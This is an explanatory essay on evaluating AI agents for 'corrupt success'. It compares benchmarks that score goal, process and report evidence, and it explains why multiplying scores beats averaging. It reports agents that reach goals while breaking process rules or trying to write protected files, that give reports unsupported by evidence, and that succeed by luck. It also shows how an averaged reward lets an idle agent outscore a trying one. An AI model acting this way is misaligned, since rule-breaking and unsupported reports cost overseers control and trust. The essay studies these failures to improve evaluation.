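A fourth benchmark found very few corrupt successes. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on 24 invented tasks, such as rebooking a trip, matching invoices and repairing software. It scored the goal, the process and the evidence for the agent's report separately. The agents reached the goal in 276 of the runs where all three scores applied. Three of these 276 runs broke a process rule, and eight lacked evidence for the agent's report.

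| Study | What a successful run also had to satisfy | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Six requirements on actions and statements | 27–78%, depending on model and tasks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Rules from the agent's instructions and a predicted plan | 83% |
| Yu and colleagues | Legal and procedural requirements | 80% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A few forbidden actions per task, and evidence for the report | 4% |

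The tasks and models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Zhu and colleagues tested mostly small models, and it would be surprising if these were twenty times less likely to break rules than the others. Zhu and colleagues probably used fewer and narrower rules. A rate of corrupt success is therefore hard to interpret without the list of rules used to measure it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers separate mandatory rules from optional guidance when they write an agent's instructions. At present the same instructions may contain an identity check and a ban on subjective comments, both phrased as commands. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set the requirements separately for each kind of work. They measure many aspects of a run, then apply a rule, fixed in advance, for which ones are required for success. In a hospital audit, for example, an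 agent might have to use the right time window and cite the patient's records as well as reach the right verdict.

Another test is whether the same conduct would lead to a bad result in different circumstances. Zhu and colleagues tried something like this with twelve of their tasks. When the agent took an action such as making a booking or submitting a refund, the system replied that the request was "pending". The request had gone through in half of the runs, and the agent could check whether it had.

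The agents received this reply in 310 runs, and in 235 of them they neither checked whether the request had gone through nor successfully retried it. The request had gone through in 119 of those 235 runs, and 52 of the 119 reached the goal. None of the other 116 did. A benchmark that included only requests that had gone through would have passed the 52 runs, even though the agents succeeded by luck.

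A tester can turn some rules about actions into differences in the final state. To see whether a missing identity check matters, the tester can have an impostor call and check whether the account changes. To see whether a missing confirmation matters, the tester can include a customer who would say no if asked to confirm. No judge has to read the transcript, and an agent that protects the account in an unexpected way still passes. Most formatting rules would go untested, since breaking them rarely changes the final state.

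Checking the final state doesn't cover everything. A customer who would have agreed to a refund may still object that nobody asked, because consent matters to people even when the result is the same. And a bank must make its Regulation E disclosure even to a customer who already knows the address. In such cases the evaluator has to look at the transcript.

### Multiplying and averaging

Once an evaluator has scores for the result and the route, they may need to combine them. Zhu and colleagues multiply. G is 1 if the agent reached the goal, P is 1 if it broke no process rule, and E is 1 if the evidence supports its report. The joint score is J = G × P × E. They illustrate it with the first four rows of this table, to which the last row and the averages are additions:

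| Run | G | P | E | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repaired program passes all tests, the agent ran them, and it left protected files alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but the agent never ran the tests on its final version | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The same as the first, but the agent earlier tried to write to a protected file | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A revised document still has one wrong value, but the log of changes is accurate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
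| The agent does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.67 for three quite different failures, and an agent that does nothing still gets a third of the marks. Process rules mostly forbid things, so an agent that does nothing obeys them. In the ordinary version of the tasks, one model earned a perfect process score without completing any of them, largely because the software couldn't read its tool calls.

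An average would be a bad training signal for the same reason. Suppose an agent that attempts a hard task reaches the goal, with good evidence, 20% of the time and breaks a rule half the time. Its average score is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.30, less than the 0.33 an agent would get for sitting idle and breaking no rules. Like a vacuum rewarded for sucking, the idle agent earns points for its behaviour without producing the result. Multiplying the three scores instead would give the idle agent zero.

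The product hides the reason for a failure, so Zhu and colleagues report its parts too. The gap between reaching the goal and full success splits neatly in two:

G − J = G(1 − P) + GP(1 − E)

The first term counts runs that reached the goal by breaking a rule, and the second counts runs that reached it properly but lacked evidence. In their results, these terms are 3 and 8, which together make up the gap of 276 − 265 = 11 runs.

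AgentPex compromises by taking a weighted average of its checks and capping the total at the lowest score on any critical check. An agent with an average of 90 and a lowest critical score of 60 therefore gets 60. The cap prevents good marks elsewhere from making up for a serious failure, but an agent can still lose points twice for one mistake if it falls under two overlapping rules.

Multiplication also gives no credit for partial success. Anthropic argues in its guide that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, is better than one that fails at once. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tracks partial progress. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing earlier ones. A language model reads the whole run and records where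 the agent made progress and where it got stuck.

"Process" here means progress and efficiency, not obedience to rules. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, while its score on OSWorld was 83.4%. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure what OSWorld's final checks miss. The detailed record is more informative, showing that in one run Opus 5 completed all the subgoals but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, which a check of the final files would not reveal. As in Cao and colleagues' study, the judge was also one of the models being evaluated. This time the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked itself below four other models, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out some favouritism, since it might have deserved a lower rank.

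A product of ones and zeros also can't go below zero, so an agent that has already failed loses nothing by breaking rules. This weakness matters most when the product serves as a training reward. A run that fails to book a hotel scores 0, and so does one that fails and also sends the customer's passport number to a stranger. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by letting a company set a limit on losses, separate from the success rate it requires. The company can then reject an agent whose failures are rare but very expensive.
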